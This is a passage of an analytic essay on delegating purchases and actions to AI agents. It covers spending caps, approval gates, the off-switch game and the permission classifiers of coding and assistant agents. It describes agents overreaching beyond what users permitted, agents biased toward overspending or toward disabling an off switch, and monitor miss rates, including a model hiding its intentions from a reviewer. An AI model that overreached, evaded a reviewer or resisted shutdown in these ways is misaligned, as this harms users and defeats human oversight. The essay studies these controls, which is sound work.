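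The weights matter when the biases differ. Suppose the agent's bias is $300 on the laptop but only $100 on the phone. Under a plain $1,400 total, the agent moves $100 from the phone to the laptop, and the traveller's loss per purchase rises from 0.0417 to 0.0517. The biases enter the agent's loss through Σbᵢyᵢ, which is proportional to three times the laptop price plus the phone price. The traveller should therefore fix that weighted sum at $2,800 instead of fixing the plain total. Each extra dollar spent on the laptop then means spending three dollars less on the phone, and the traveller's loss falls back to 0.0417.

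### Caps on items nobody disagrees about

The traveller and an agent with equal biases agree on how to divide any given total and disagree only about how much money to leave unspent. Even so, in one of the four cases in the table, separate caps on the items work better than a limit on the total alone.

*Delegating Resource Allocations in a Multidimensional World* (Galperti, 2015) explains why caps on single goods can help when a limit on total spending doesn't. Its main example is a person who divides an income between several goods and savings, and who tends to save too little. A minimum-savings rule, which amounts to a ceiling on total spending, works when many goods look worth buying at once. But when only one good is unusually attractive, the person may overspend while staying under the ceiling. A cap on that good then forces the person to buy a worse combination of goods, which makes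 spending less rewarding and leaves more for savings.

Galperti finds that when the bias is weak enough, the best policy always includes caps on particular goods, and sometimes consists only of these caps. When the bias is strong, the best policy is the savings rule alone, because a worse combination of goods then does little to discourage spending. The later *A theory of personal budgeting* (2019) states this result for goods that meet certain conditions on substitutability and on how demand responds to income. The two-purchase columns of the table show a similar pattern, with separate caps doing better than the ceiling at a $100 bias and much worse at $300.

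A long list of category limits may be a sign of mild conflict. Such a list helps only if the agent knows something about which categories should get the money. If the agent knows only whether it is a good time to spend overall, a limit on total spending is usually enough.

Galperti applies the same reasoning to firms. An owner whose manager neglects research might cap advertising spending on particular products, even though the two agree on how to divide an advertising budget. An employer who thinks a worker takes too many breaks might set a minimum time for certain tasks.

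### Using the gap between two decisions

A joint limit can also help when a single fact settles both decisions. Suppose the right price is the same for the outbound and return tickets, but the agent would like to spend $100 too much on the outbound ticket and $300 too much on the return, because the second airline pays a higher commission. The agent then wants the return ticket to cost $200 more than the outbound one, while the traveller wants the two prices to be equal.

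The traveller can require the agent to choose the same price for both tickets, up to $1,000 each. Under this rule, the agent behaves as if it had a $200 bias on both tickets. The loss per ticket is 0.0293, compared with 0.0500 under free delegation and 0.0313 under the best separate caps. *Multidimensional communication mechanisms* (Koessler and Martimort, 2008) contains the mirror image of this rule, for an agent that leans too low instead of too high.

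The rule they find optimal replaces the straight line with a curve. An agent that has found a low right price is tempted to act as if it were higher. The curve discourages this by moving the gap between the two prices further from the agent's preferred $200 as the average price rises. This also makes the traveller worse off, because the gap is usually not the one the traveller wants either. Under this rule, the agent never gets its favourite pair of prices and chooses a different pair for every right price, whereas under a simple cap it chooses the same price for a range of right prices. When the two biases are close, the straight line does nearly as well.

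In the published version of *Optimal delegation with multi-dimensional decisions* (2012), Koessler and Martimort conclude that delegation is always strictly valuable if the biases on the two decisions differ. This is surprising because, on a single decision, a cap leaves the agent no real choice once the bias reaches $500. For example, if the biases are $600 on the outbound ticket and $1,000 on the return, the traveller could require three times the outbound price plus five times the return price to equal $5,600. If the right price is $1,200, the agent will then buy an $847 outbound ticket and a $612 return. Spending $700 on each ticket without consulting the agent would give a loss of 0.0833 per ticket, and this rule lowers it to 0.0784. The gain is tiny, but delegating either ticket alone would bring no gain.

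McGovern and colleagues point to a more general treatment by Kleiner (2025), which allows lotteries as well as fixed choices. Kleiner uses the agent's indirect utility, which is the highest utility the agent can get from a menu in each state. If losses are quadratic, this is the maximum of a set of linear functions, one for each item on the menu, plus a term that the menu doesn't affect. Without that term the function is convex, so the search for the best menu becomes a search over convex functions.

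### When the principal does not know the agent's bias

Frankel's *Aligned Delegation* studies a principal who knows how likely each state is but not what the agent wants. The principal looks for the rule that gives the best result if the agent is the worst possible type. The title refers to rules under which every possible type of agent behaves as if it shared the principal's preferences.

If the agent has a constant bias of unknown and possibly unlimited size, the principal's best rule is to fix the total. Under any other rule, an agent with an enormous bias would pick from the permitted choices with the highest total, or the lowest if its bias is downwards, and use the facts only to choose among those. The principal would do at least as well with this agent by fixing that total and letting it divide the money freely, because it would then divide the money as the principal wants.

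A fixed total protects against only one kind of bias, a tendency to lean up or down. Frankel gives the example of a teacher who has to keep the class average at a set level but likes to give everyone a B. A shopping agent with the same habit would spend $700 on every purchase, and the traveller would gain nothing from its knowledge. If the agent may also overreact or underreact to the facts, the principal should fix the sum of the squared amounts as well as the total, which determines how spread out the amounts are. With two purchases, this leaves two amounts that the agent can assign in either order, so the rule becomes a ranking.

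Under a ranking rule, the traveller sets the amounts in advance and the agent decides which purchase gets which amount. This is the best rule against any agent that gains more from a higher amount when the right amount is higher, whatever its other preferences. The losses are the same as when the agent gives its ranking as advice. For ten purchases, the loss is therefore nearly twice that under a fixed total, which protects against a narrower range of preferences.

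All these figures assume that the agent knows every right price before it buys anything. In practice, purchases often come up one at a time, and the agent has to settle the laptop price before it knows what the phone should cost. Frankel shows that a fixed total for two purchases then loses 0.0625 on each instead of 0.0417. Extending the calculation to n purchases gives a loss per purchase of

σ²(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n.

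For ten purchases, this loss is 0.0244, almost three times the loss when the agent knows everything at the start. With a $100 bias, a fixed total beats free delegation when there are at least nine purchases if the agent sees them all at once, but at least 35 are needed if they arrive one by one.

A ranking is impossible here, so the agent instead gets a quota, which is a list of amounts that it uses up as it goes. The best list for two purchases is $575 and $825, with a loss of 0.0677 on each purchase. For a sequence of purchases, Frankel needs a stronger assumption, because both sides must agree on how today's purchase compares with an uncertain future one.

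Quotas also cause errors by chance. Suppose each purchase is equally likely to deserve a high or a low budget, and the agent must give exactly five out of ten the high one. Even an honest agent must give the wrong budget to 1.2 of them on average. With a hundred purchases and a quota of fifty, the average is about 4. According to McGovern and colleagues' summary, Ball and Kattwinkel (2026) put a limit on the errors from such bad luck and from setting the quota wrongly, and show that no other way of linking the decisions can improve on that guarantee.

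### When the right prices move together

A fixed total works because high and low right prices tend to offset each other. If every pair of right prices has a correlation of ρ, the loss per purchase is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With ten purchases, a correlation of 0.5 raises the loss per purchase to 0.0458, from 0.0083 with no correlation. Above a correlation of about 0.6, separate $900 caps work better than a fixed total for an agent with a $300 bias. If all the right prices rise and fall together, a fixed total is no better than spending $700 on every purchase.

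McGovern and colleagues study a principal who knows the agent's bias but not how likely the different states are or how they are related. The principal wants the rule with the best worst-case result, and the rule may respond to the agent's report with a lottery over amounts. McGovern and colleagues prove that no joint rule gives a better guarantee than applying the best single-decision rule to each decision separately.

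In the worst case, one random draw determines the state of every decision. The decisions are then copies of one another, so a single-decision rule with a suitable lottery can match the average result of any joint rule. Separate rules guarantee at least that average result, because each rule's guarantee holds whatever happens on the other decisions.

The best single-decision rule here, from McGovern and colleagues, gives the agent a lottery whose average is below what it wants. The lottery gets riskier as the agent requests more, up to a point where all higher requests get the same lottery, and the agent dislikes risk as much as the principal does. At a $300 bias, this lowers the worst-case loss to 0.0815. An ordinary cap can't guarantee a loss below 0.09, because in some states the agent can overspend by the full $300. At a $100 bias, the lottery's improvement over a cap is negligible. A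 fixed total of $700 per purchase guarantees only that the loss won't exceed 0.25, which is the loss if every right price is $200 or every one is $1,200.

The result requires the decisions to be alike, apart from relabelling the states and rescaling the amounts. The agent may favour too high an amount on one purchase and too low an amount on another, but if the right amount equals the state and the biases are constant, the two biases must be the same size. If one were $100 and the other $300, the proof would not apply, and a joint rule might help.

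Frankel assumes that the principal knows the distribution of states but not the bias. McGovern and colleagues assume the reverse, which is why they reach the opposite conclusion about linking decisions. A fixed total still works if the bias is very large, but it fails if the right prices all move together. Separate rules designed for a particular bias don't depend on how prices are related, but they can do badly if the bias is much larger than expected.

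For everyday purchases, a traveller can look up past prices far more easily than they can discover an AI agent's biases, and this favours a joint limit. Separate limits are safer in an unfamiliar market, or when one event could raise all the prices at once, as a holiday weekend does for flights and hotels.

### Spending limits for shopping agents

A user can set such limits in a payment mandate, a digitally signed record of what an agent may buy and on what terms. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by AI agents, uses these mandates. A seller can use a mandate as proof that the user authorised a purchase, but the user still has to decide whether to limit each purchase, the total, or both.

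Limits on each item are probably enough when an agent with a small bias makes only a few purchases. If the agent makes many purchases or may be badly biased, the user should also limit the total. A simple dollar limit on the total works if the agent's bias is the same for every purchase. If some sellers pay the agent's developer a commission, the user could count each dollar spent with them as more than a dollar against that limit.

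The models also assume a fixed number of purchases. A real agent might drop a purchase to spend more on the rest, or leave an expensive one for the user to make separately. The user would therefore have to specify what the budget must cover as well as how large it is.

A fixed total makes the bias irrelevant only if the agent also cares about the right prices, because that concern guides how it divides the money. An agent that cared only about a flat percentage commission would be indifferent between a good laptop with a cheap phone and a cheap laptop with a good phone. The limit would still keep it from overspending, but the user would have no reason to expect a sensible division.

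A joint limit is also harder to enforce than a limit on one purchase. A seller can check a single price against a signed mandate, but usually can't see what the agent has spent elsewhere. The card issuer or payment app would have to keep a running total across all sellers and refuse any payment that would push the total over the limit. If the agent had a second card or mandate outside that total, it could overspend on one purchase without giving up anything on another.

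## Approval gates: the agent proposes, the principal accepts or refuses

A card issuer that refuses payments over a limit follows a rule the user has set in advance. The traveller could instead approve or refuse each purchase before it goes through. With this kind of approval gate, the agent proposes an action, and if the principal refuses it, a default takes effect.

A gate gives the traveller less choice than advice does. If the agent advises spending $600, she can still buy a $500 ticket, but if it proposes a $600 ticket, she can only accept it or take the default. A gate also gives the agent less freedom than delegation does, because the traveller can refuse any proposal she thinks is worse than the default. Each side's power therefore depends heavily on the default.

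### Proposals that are just good enough

Suppose an AI agent runs a company's website and proposes each month how many servers to rent. The company knows it wants 50, and having too many is as bad as having too few by the same number. If it refuses, it gets no servers. Since 100 servers are no worse than none, an agent that wants as many as possible can propose 100 and get them. In general, a company that wants x servers and would otherwise have a smaller number d accepts any proposal up to 2x − d. If losing the website would be worse than paying for 50 unnecessary servers, the agent can get more than 100.

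Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed this power for public budgets. In their model, an official such as a school superintendent wants the largest possible budget, and voters can only approve the proposal or accept a fallback level of spending set by law. As long as the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it further can only raise the budget voters approve.

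One of their examples is a highway department that proposes to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive the replacement the department can get approved, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority approves a bridge so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one.

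Romer and Rosenthal also found that voters can be better off when the official may raise some taxes without asking them. The company could do the same by letting the agent rent 30 servers without approval. A refusal would then leave it with 30 servers instead of none, and the agent couldn't get more than 70 approved. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal warned that zero-base budgeting, which makes agencies justify their whole budgets from scratch, might strengthen the agencies. Legislators who won't let an important programme's budget fall to zero will approve almost any budget the agency proposes.

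### What a proposal reveals

The company in this example knows what it wants, but the traveller doesn't know the right price of a ticket. She has to judge a proposal partly by what she can infer from it about that price, and should refuse it only if the default then looks better.

Mylovanov's *Veto-based delegation* (2008) proved that a principal who chooses the default well can achieve the best possible delegation outcome with a gate. An earlier working paper (Mylovanov, 2004) illustrated this with the same uniform scale and constant bias as the ticket example, where the right default is 1 − b, the same as the best cap. If the agent has a $100 bias, a refusal commits the traveller to buying an $1,100 ticket.

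If the right price is $500, the agent proposes its favourite, a $600 ticket. The traveller can work out that $500 would be better, but her only alternative is the default $1,100 ticket, so she accepts. She accepts every other proposal below $1,100 for the same reason. A proposal of $1,150 would suggest that the right price is $1,050, so she would refuse it, because $1,100 is closer. The agent therefore has the same choices as under a cap of $1,100, and the traveller's loss is the same 0.0087. With a $300 bias, the default should be a $900 ticket, and the loss is 0.0540.

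The gate also removes the temptation to break a promised cap, because the traveller can't respond to a $600 proposal by buying the $500 ticket. Mylovanov shows that the gate works only if the principal can do almost nothing except accept or refuse. If the traveller could also fall back on a $500 ticket, she would use it to overrule every proposal between $500 and $700, and the agent's proposals would stop revealing what it knows.

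An expensive default is consistent with Romer and Rosenthal's finding that a bad default helps the agent, because the effect depends on which side of the right choice the default is on. The agent wants to overspend, so a default that is too cheap lets it present overspending as the lesser evil. When the default is too expensive, anything cheaper that the agent proposes is an improvement. The expensive default works only because the agent's bias is limited. An agent that simply wanted the most expensive ticket would make unacceptable proposals and get the $1,100 ticket every time.

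For a gate to reproduce every outcome that a delegation set can, the agent also must not lean too high when the right price is low and too low when it is high. With an agent that pulls prices towards the middle like this, a gate may still reproduce the best outcome. In one of Mylovanov's examples, the agent always wants the price halfway between the right one and the middle of the scale, which for the traveller is $700. The best policy is to let the agent choose freely, and a gate with a $700 default achieves this because the agent's choice is always closer to the right price than $700 is.

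If a gate and a cap can lead to the same result, a principal might prefer the gate because it is simpler to specify. Mylovanov points out that a delegation set has to describe every permitted decision, while a gate needs only a default. This is an advantage when nobody could list an AI agent's possible actions in advance. The principal may also have a legal reason to prefer a gate. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal may be liable for an agent's unauthorised act if outsiders had reason to think it was authorised. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers lost a US Supreme Court case on this principle in 1982, after a member issued an unofficial opinion that a company's product was unsafe. The society then required each opinion to be approved by someone who had not helped to prepare it.

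### Gates compared with full delegation

Most defaults are not so well chosen. Suppose refusal means buying a basic $500 ticket, and the agent has a $100 bias. If the right price is $500, the traveller will infer this from an honest proposal of $600 and refuse it.

In one equilibrium, the agent proposes its favourite price if that price is below $500 or above $900, and otherwise proposes whichever of $500, $700 and $900 is closest to its favourite. The traveller refuses any other price between $500 and $900. When the agent proposes $700, she learns only that the right price is between $500 and $700, which is just enough to make her accept. Her loss is 0.0113, compared with 0.0100 under full delegation and 0.0308 if she takes advice. So the gate can be much better than advice even when the default is badly placed, but the traveller would do better still to let the agent buy the ticket.

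This pattern is behind Dessein's finding that a veto usually makes the principal worse off. His result takes the default as given. As Mylovanov restates it for the uniform scale, full delegation is better than a gate if the bias is at most a third of the distance from the default to the top of the scale. For the traveller, that limit is $233 if the default is a $500 ticket, but only $100 if it is a $900 ticket. With larger biases the gate is better, provided the principal isn't too averse to large errors.

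The comparison also depends on which equilibrium the two sides are in, since a gate usually has several. Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2018), in *Equilibrium Informativeness In Veto Games*, identified the most informative one and found that it supports Dessein's conclusion. They apply their model to a doctor who earns more by overtreating and a patient who can only accept or refuse. Besides the unnecessary treatment, the patient suffers from knowing less about what is wrong, and this lack of information can do substantial harm. Insurance helps both sides by improving communication, presumably because an insured patient has less reason to refuse.

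Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, disputes Dessein's conclusion. In his model, a veto is better than delegation at any feasible level of disagreement if it deters the agent from low-quality projects it would otherwise carry out, and if such projects are common enough. Dessein's result fits decisions about how much to spend, as with a ticket, where a veto mainly distorts the proposals. Marino's fits decisions about whether to act at all, which is often the choice when an AI agent could delete a database or email a client. In those cases, the main benefit of the gate may be that it deters the agent from making bad proposals.

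A gate can even get information from an agent that always prefers the same option, if the principal sometimes refuses at random. Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, describe a policy maker and an adviser who knows whether a mild or an aggressive policy is suitable. A suitable policy is worth 1 to the policy maker, an unsuitable one −3, and keeping the current policy 0. The adviser gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one and 0 from the current one, whether or not the policy is suitable.

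The policy maker can commit to approving every mild proposal and half of the aggressive ones. The adviser then expects 1 from either proposal and has no reason to lie. If the two cases are equally likely, the policy maker expects 0.75, compared with 0 from never changing anything. Software could carry out random refusals more reliably than a person, who would be tempted to approve an aggressive proposal after inferring that it was suitable. But the probability has to be exactly right, because if the policy maker refused slightly more than half of the aggressive proposals, this adviser would always propose the mild policy.

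### When the proposer has to guess what will pass

The agent that rents servers gets so much approved because it knows exactly what the company will accept. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies a proposer who doesn't know what the other side will accept and may offer a menu of options instead of a single proposal.

Suppose a shop's AI agent sells subscriptions on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the most expensive). The agent's ideal is 1, the customer's is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and each side's loss is the squared distance from its ideal. If the agent offers only the most expensive subscription, half of customers refuse, and its average loss is 0.50. Its best single offer is 2/3, which lowers the average loss to 0.41. If it offers every subscription on the scale, its average loss falls to 0.33, and each customer gets her ideal even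 though the agent controls the offers.

Kartik and colleagues show that the proposer does best by offering everything whenever higher ideals are no more likely than lower ones. If higher ideals are more likely and the proposer's loss grows in proportion to the outcome's distance from its own favourite, it should offer only that favourite. In intermediate cases, it may be best to offer everything above some minimum. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2026) extends the theory of optimal menus to several decisions at once, including cases where the party choosing from the menu has a veto.

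Under a spending cap, a principal gives an agent more freedom when their interests are closer. Under an approval gate, a principal who is more likely to agree with the agent gets less choice, because the agent faces less risk of a refusal. An assistant that has learned a user's tastes from years of purchases may therefore have less reason to offer a range of options. If it is biased, it can also use that knowledge to find the worst proposal the user would still accept.

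### An agent that gains by asking

In the cases so far, the principal needs the gate because the agent is biased. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead consider a robot that wants only what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. They ask when the robot would choose to wait, even though it could disable the switch.

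Suppose an agent is considering moving a traveller to an earlier flight. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the change is worth $100 to her and a 20% chance that it makes her miss a meeting, at a cost of $200. On average, acting immediately is worth $40 and doing nothing is worth $0. If the agent asks and she always answers correctly, she can get the $100 without risking the $200 loss, so asking is worth $80 on average.

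Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a rational human never makes such an agent worse off, and makes it strictly better off if the action could turn out either good or bad. The agent benefits because it learns from a refusal that the action would have been harmful.

Human error weakens this incentive. If the traveller gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth 80 − 120ε dollars, so the agent should ask only if she is wrong less than a third of the time. If the agent is 98% sure that she wants the change, it should ask only if she is wrong less than 4% of the time. An agent that is completely certain should ask only someone who never makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the danger of a robot being too sure of what an irrational human wants.

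The original paper assumes, more realistically, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If U is the value of the action to the human and the robot's beliefs about it follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the robot's gain from asking is

σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrides what the robot would have done on its own. The second term is what overriding would cost if people did it at random, and the first is the benefit of their approving good actions more often than bad ones. For a human who approves everything, both terms are zero when the robot expects the action to be good, so it gains nothing by asking. (The next section looks at how often users of deployed agents refuse.)

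Sometimes an agent shouldn't ask for approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. Making an agent less certain than its evidence justifies would make it more willing to ask but less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. The researchers' result also assumes that the human's answer is the agent's only source of information. If the agent could get the same information another way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, get the information, and then decide for itself.

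The argument fails for a sufficiently biased agent. If the airline's commission added more than $200 to the value of the change for the agent, the agent would prefer not to ask, because a refusal would cost the agent more than it saved the traveller. The developer would then have to enforce the gate outside the agent, for example by withholding the airline password until the traveller approves.

The off-switch game also reverses who knows what in Mylovanov's model, where the principal learns only from the proposal. The traveller knows about her meeting and the agent doesn't, so her answer adds information. A user asked to approve code she can't read is closer to Mylovanov's principal, and her approval adds little unless the default deters bad proposals.

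### Designing a gate

With most AI agents, if the principal refuses a proposed action, presumably nothing happens. This is a safe default for a marketing email, but a poor one for a server that is about to fail. In the server example, the company could make last month's number of servers the default, so that refusing a proposal would not create an emergency.

The principal also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Mylovanov describes two procedures that the British Parliament uses for legislation it has delegated. Under one, Parliament must explicitly approve the legislation, while under the other it becomes law unless Parliament rejects it within 40 days. Letting an agent go ahead after an hour of silence resembles the second procedure, and in effect delegates the action whenever the user is asleep or busy.

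Alternatives weaken the agent's power to make take-it-or-leave-it offers. If the company could also choose a standard package of 40 servers, the most the agent could get would fall from 100 servers to 60. The company knows how many servers it needs and has nothing to learn from the proposal, so the advice here is the opposite of Mylovanov's, which is to leave the principal almost no other options. A traveller who relies on the agent to know the right price has more to lose from alternatives, since an agent that expects her to choose a cheaper one may stop making proposals that reveal what it knows. The experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues suggests that this may not be a serious problem yet. Alternatives that the agent can influence give weaker protection. If the agent only had to include a half-sized version of each proposal, it could propose 200 servers and the company would still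 end up with 100.

An approval gate protects the principal best when she can easily refuse. She can turn down a draft email or a laptop that will still be on sale next week, so the agent has to propose something she wants. If she must fly tomorrow and there is one seat left, she will accept almost any price, and a spending cap she set the week before would protect her better. She could also require the agent to send its proposal while there is still time to buy a different ticket.

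## How AI agents sort actions into those they take and those they propose

An AI agent needs a rule for which actions require a person's approval. A coding agent can read hundreds of files and run dozens of commands in an afternoon, and few people would keep using one that asked permission for each one. Developers therefore sort actions in advance, using fixed lists for the clear cases and, increasingly, a second AI model for the rest.

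### From a request to an action

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug in a booking website. The agent will need to search the code, edit a few files, run tests and install a missing software package. It may also try to put the corrected version online.

Claude Code's permission mode determines which actions it takes without asking. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent stops to ask before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second model called a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Manual mode was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that it was switching individual and team subscribers to auto mode. Interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations that have configured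 the software for HIPAA, the US law on health records.

In auto mode, every action goes through the same steps, and the first one that applies settles the matter:

1. The software checks the rules that the user or the organisation has written. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt.
2. If no rule applies, the agent may read files and edit those in the project folder. It still needs clearance to change certain protected files, and it asks the user the first time it reads something outside the project.
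3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

The agent can therefore search and edit the booking site's code freely. Running the tests and installing the package go through the classifier, whose default rules allow any package the project already lists. Putting the new version online is a production deployment, which the default rules block unless the programmer has specifically approved it.

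AI agents sort actions more by whether they can be undone than by how much is at stake. An agent edits the code that charges customers' cards without asking first, even though a mistake could be very costly, because the programmer can inspect the edit before anyone uses it.

The classifier first decides quickly whether to allow an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it considers the action again in a second stage and reasons before deciding. At both stages it receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic leaves out the explanations because the agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision. In the terms of the earlier sections, the explanations are cheap talk from a party biased toward finishing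 the task. If that bias were small, they would still carry some information, but the classifier got worse at spotting overreach when Anthropic tried including both the explanations and the contents of files and web pages.

Claude Code's agent can make another proposal after a refusal, whereas in the models of veto power a refusal ends the matter. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. A limit like this is necessary with a biased agent, because it learns more about what might pass from every refusal.

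### Other ways to draw the line

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, sorts actions mainly by how far their effects can reach. It runs in a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit which files a program can change and whether it can use the internet. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* said that by default, Codex could read files, edit the current project and run commands offline without asking. It had to ask the user before doing anything beyond that.

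Users can instead send these requests to a reviewer agent. The reviewer lets low-risk and medium-risk actions proceed where policy allows, requires sufficient authorisation from the user for high-risk actions, and refuses critical ones. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to a separate reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The user therefore had to answer three questions instead of 720. One reason the paper gives for using a separate reviewer is that training pushes the main agent to complete the task, so it may treat an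 approval rule as another obstacle.

A personal assistant has no project folder to work in, and many of its actions immediately affect other people. OpenAI's dots, which work across a user's email and other apps, rely more on the user's instructions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules for what a dot may do alone and a separate check before it acts. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper and looks up the shop's price-match policy. It starts a refund request only after the user approves.

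Purchases require stricter approval. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and total, picks a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint check. OpenAI expects users to delegate more of this process over time.

Workplace agents often sort actions into reading and writing. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent called Work that asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes a similar default, but the agent's builder can change it.

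| Agent and setting | What it does without review | Who reviews the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Reads project files | The user |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Reads files and edits the project | A classifier, then the user after repeated blocks |
| Codex, default | Most actions inside the sandbox | The user |
| Codex, Auto-review | Most actions inside the sandbox | A reviewer agent |
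| Dots, purchases | Helps prepare the purchase | The user |
| Mistral's Work | Reads from connected systems | The user |

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes authority as a range from recommending, to taking reversible actions under approval, to acting directly. The dot with the television covers much of this range in a single errand. Zhu and Cai also separate authority from competence, since a company can give a weak model broad access or a strong one none. They would widen an agent's authority only as evidence grows that people can detect its failures and recover from them.

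### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached. The full classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% (about nine) of the overreaching ones. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

The 17% is a rough figure because, with 52 cases, the true rate for similar actions could easily be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also drew the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed.

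The quick first stage misses fewer overreaching actions when used alone. It missed only 6.6% of them, but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. If one action in 1,000 is an overreach, adding the second stage avoids about 780 wrongful blocks for every additional overreach it lets through. If a wrongful block costs 10 cents in delay, the second stage is worthwhile as long as the average overreach does less than $78 of damage. That seems plausible for a hobby project, but a team working on a live customer database might reasonably prefer the first stage alone.

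In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a pull request, and Claude might then try to force-push, which overwrites the shared record of earlier changes. The classifier identifies this as destructive but treats the general request as permission for the specific act. It can make the same mistake when the user has approved something similar before. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to correct this, but found no version that was a net improvement.

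In the formal models, both sides know the delegation set exactly, as when a traveller sets a $1,100 cap. But if she says "sort out my trip", someone has to work out whether that covers cancelling a hotel she has already paid for. Under Claude Code's current rules, a user who wants to lift a block has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch the agent may overwrite. The approval normally covers a single action.

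Later tests suggest that the error rate depends heavily on how clear the case is. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode had missed 11% of 1,053 plainly dangerous commands. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with a miss rate of 81% across 128 scenarios where it was unclear what the user had permitted. OpenAI's reviewer missed just under 10% of artificial cases of overreach, and Trębacz and colleagues say it should not be treated as a guarantee. They don't expect it to stop a model that hides its intentions, because such a model's requests may look harmless.

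### What people catch

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the alternative would miss. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's article on building auto mode, and 97% according to its August figures.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless, since most of what an agent proposes is harmless. OpenAI's reviewer agent approves about 99% of the requests it gets, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's human users. Better evidence comes from a coding study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. If they accepted ordinary commands about as often as users do, they approved 97% of the safe commands and 86% of the dangerous ones, so their approval gave very little information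 about whether a command was safe.

The share of dangerous commands that the testers caught also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Adding human review behind the classifier would have made almost no difference, since the testers stopped only six of the 116 commands it let through.

A programmer protecting her own work would probably do better than the testers, who were working in a purpose-built environment on projects that weren't theirs. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

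People pay more attention to some questions than to others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, but only 3% of individual actions. Some of the rejected plans are requests for changes, since a user has to decline a plan before revising it, but the gap is still large. This gap fits the off-switch game, because a user knows better than the agent what she wants built but may know less about what a particular command will do.

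### From approving to watching

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one, but they also step in more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Meanwhile, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

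Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A beginner who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and stops it when something looks wrong. Another possible explanation is that manual approval was the default at the time, and some users took a while to change a setting they never liked. Experienced users may also take on harder projects, which go wrong more often. Now that auto mode is the default, the share of people using it will be a poor measure of how far they trust the agent.

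From this evidence Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a human to approve every action. It says such a rule would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should instead consider whether someone can monitor the agent and intervene. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, which covers the code editor Cursor, Gomes and McPeak write that people who get too many approval prompts stop reading them carefully. Trębacz and colleagues add that frustrated users often switch the protections off. Anthropic's figures support this, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

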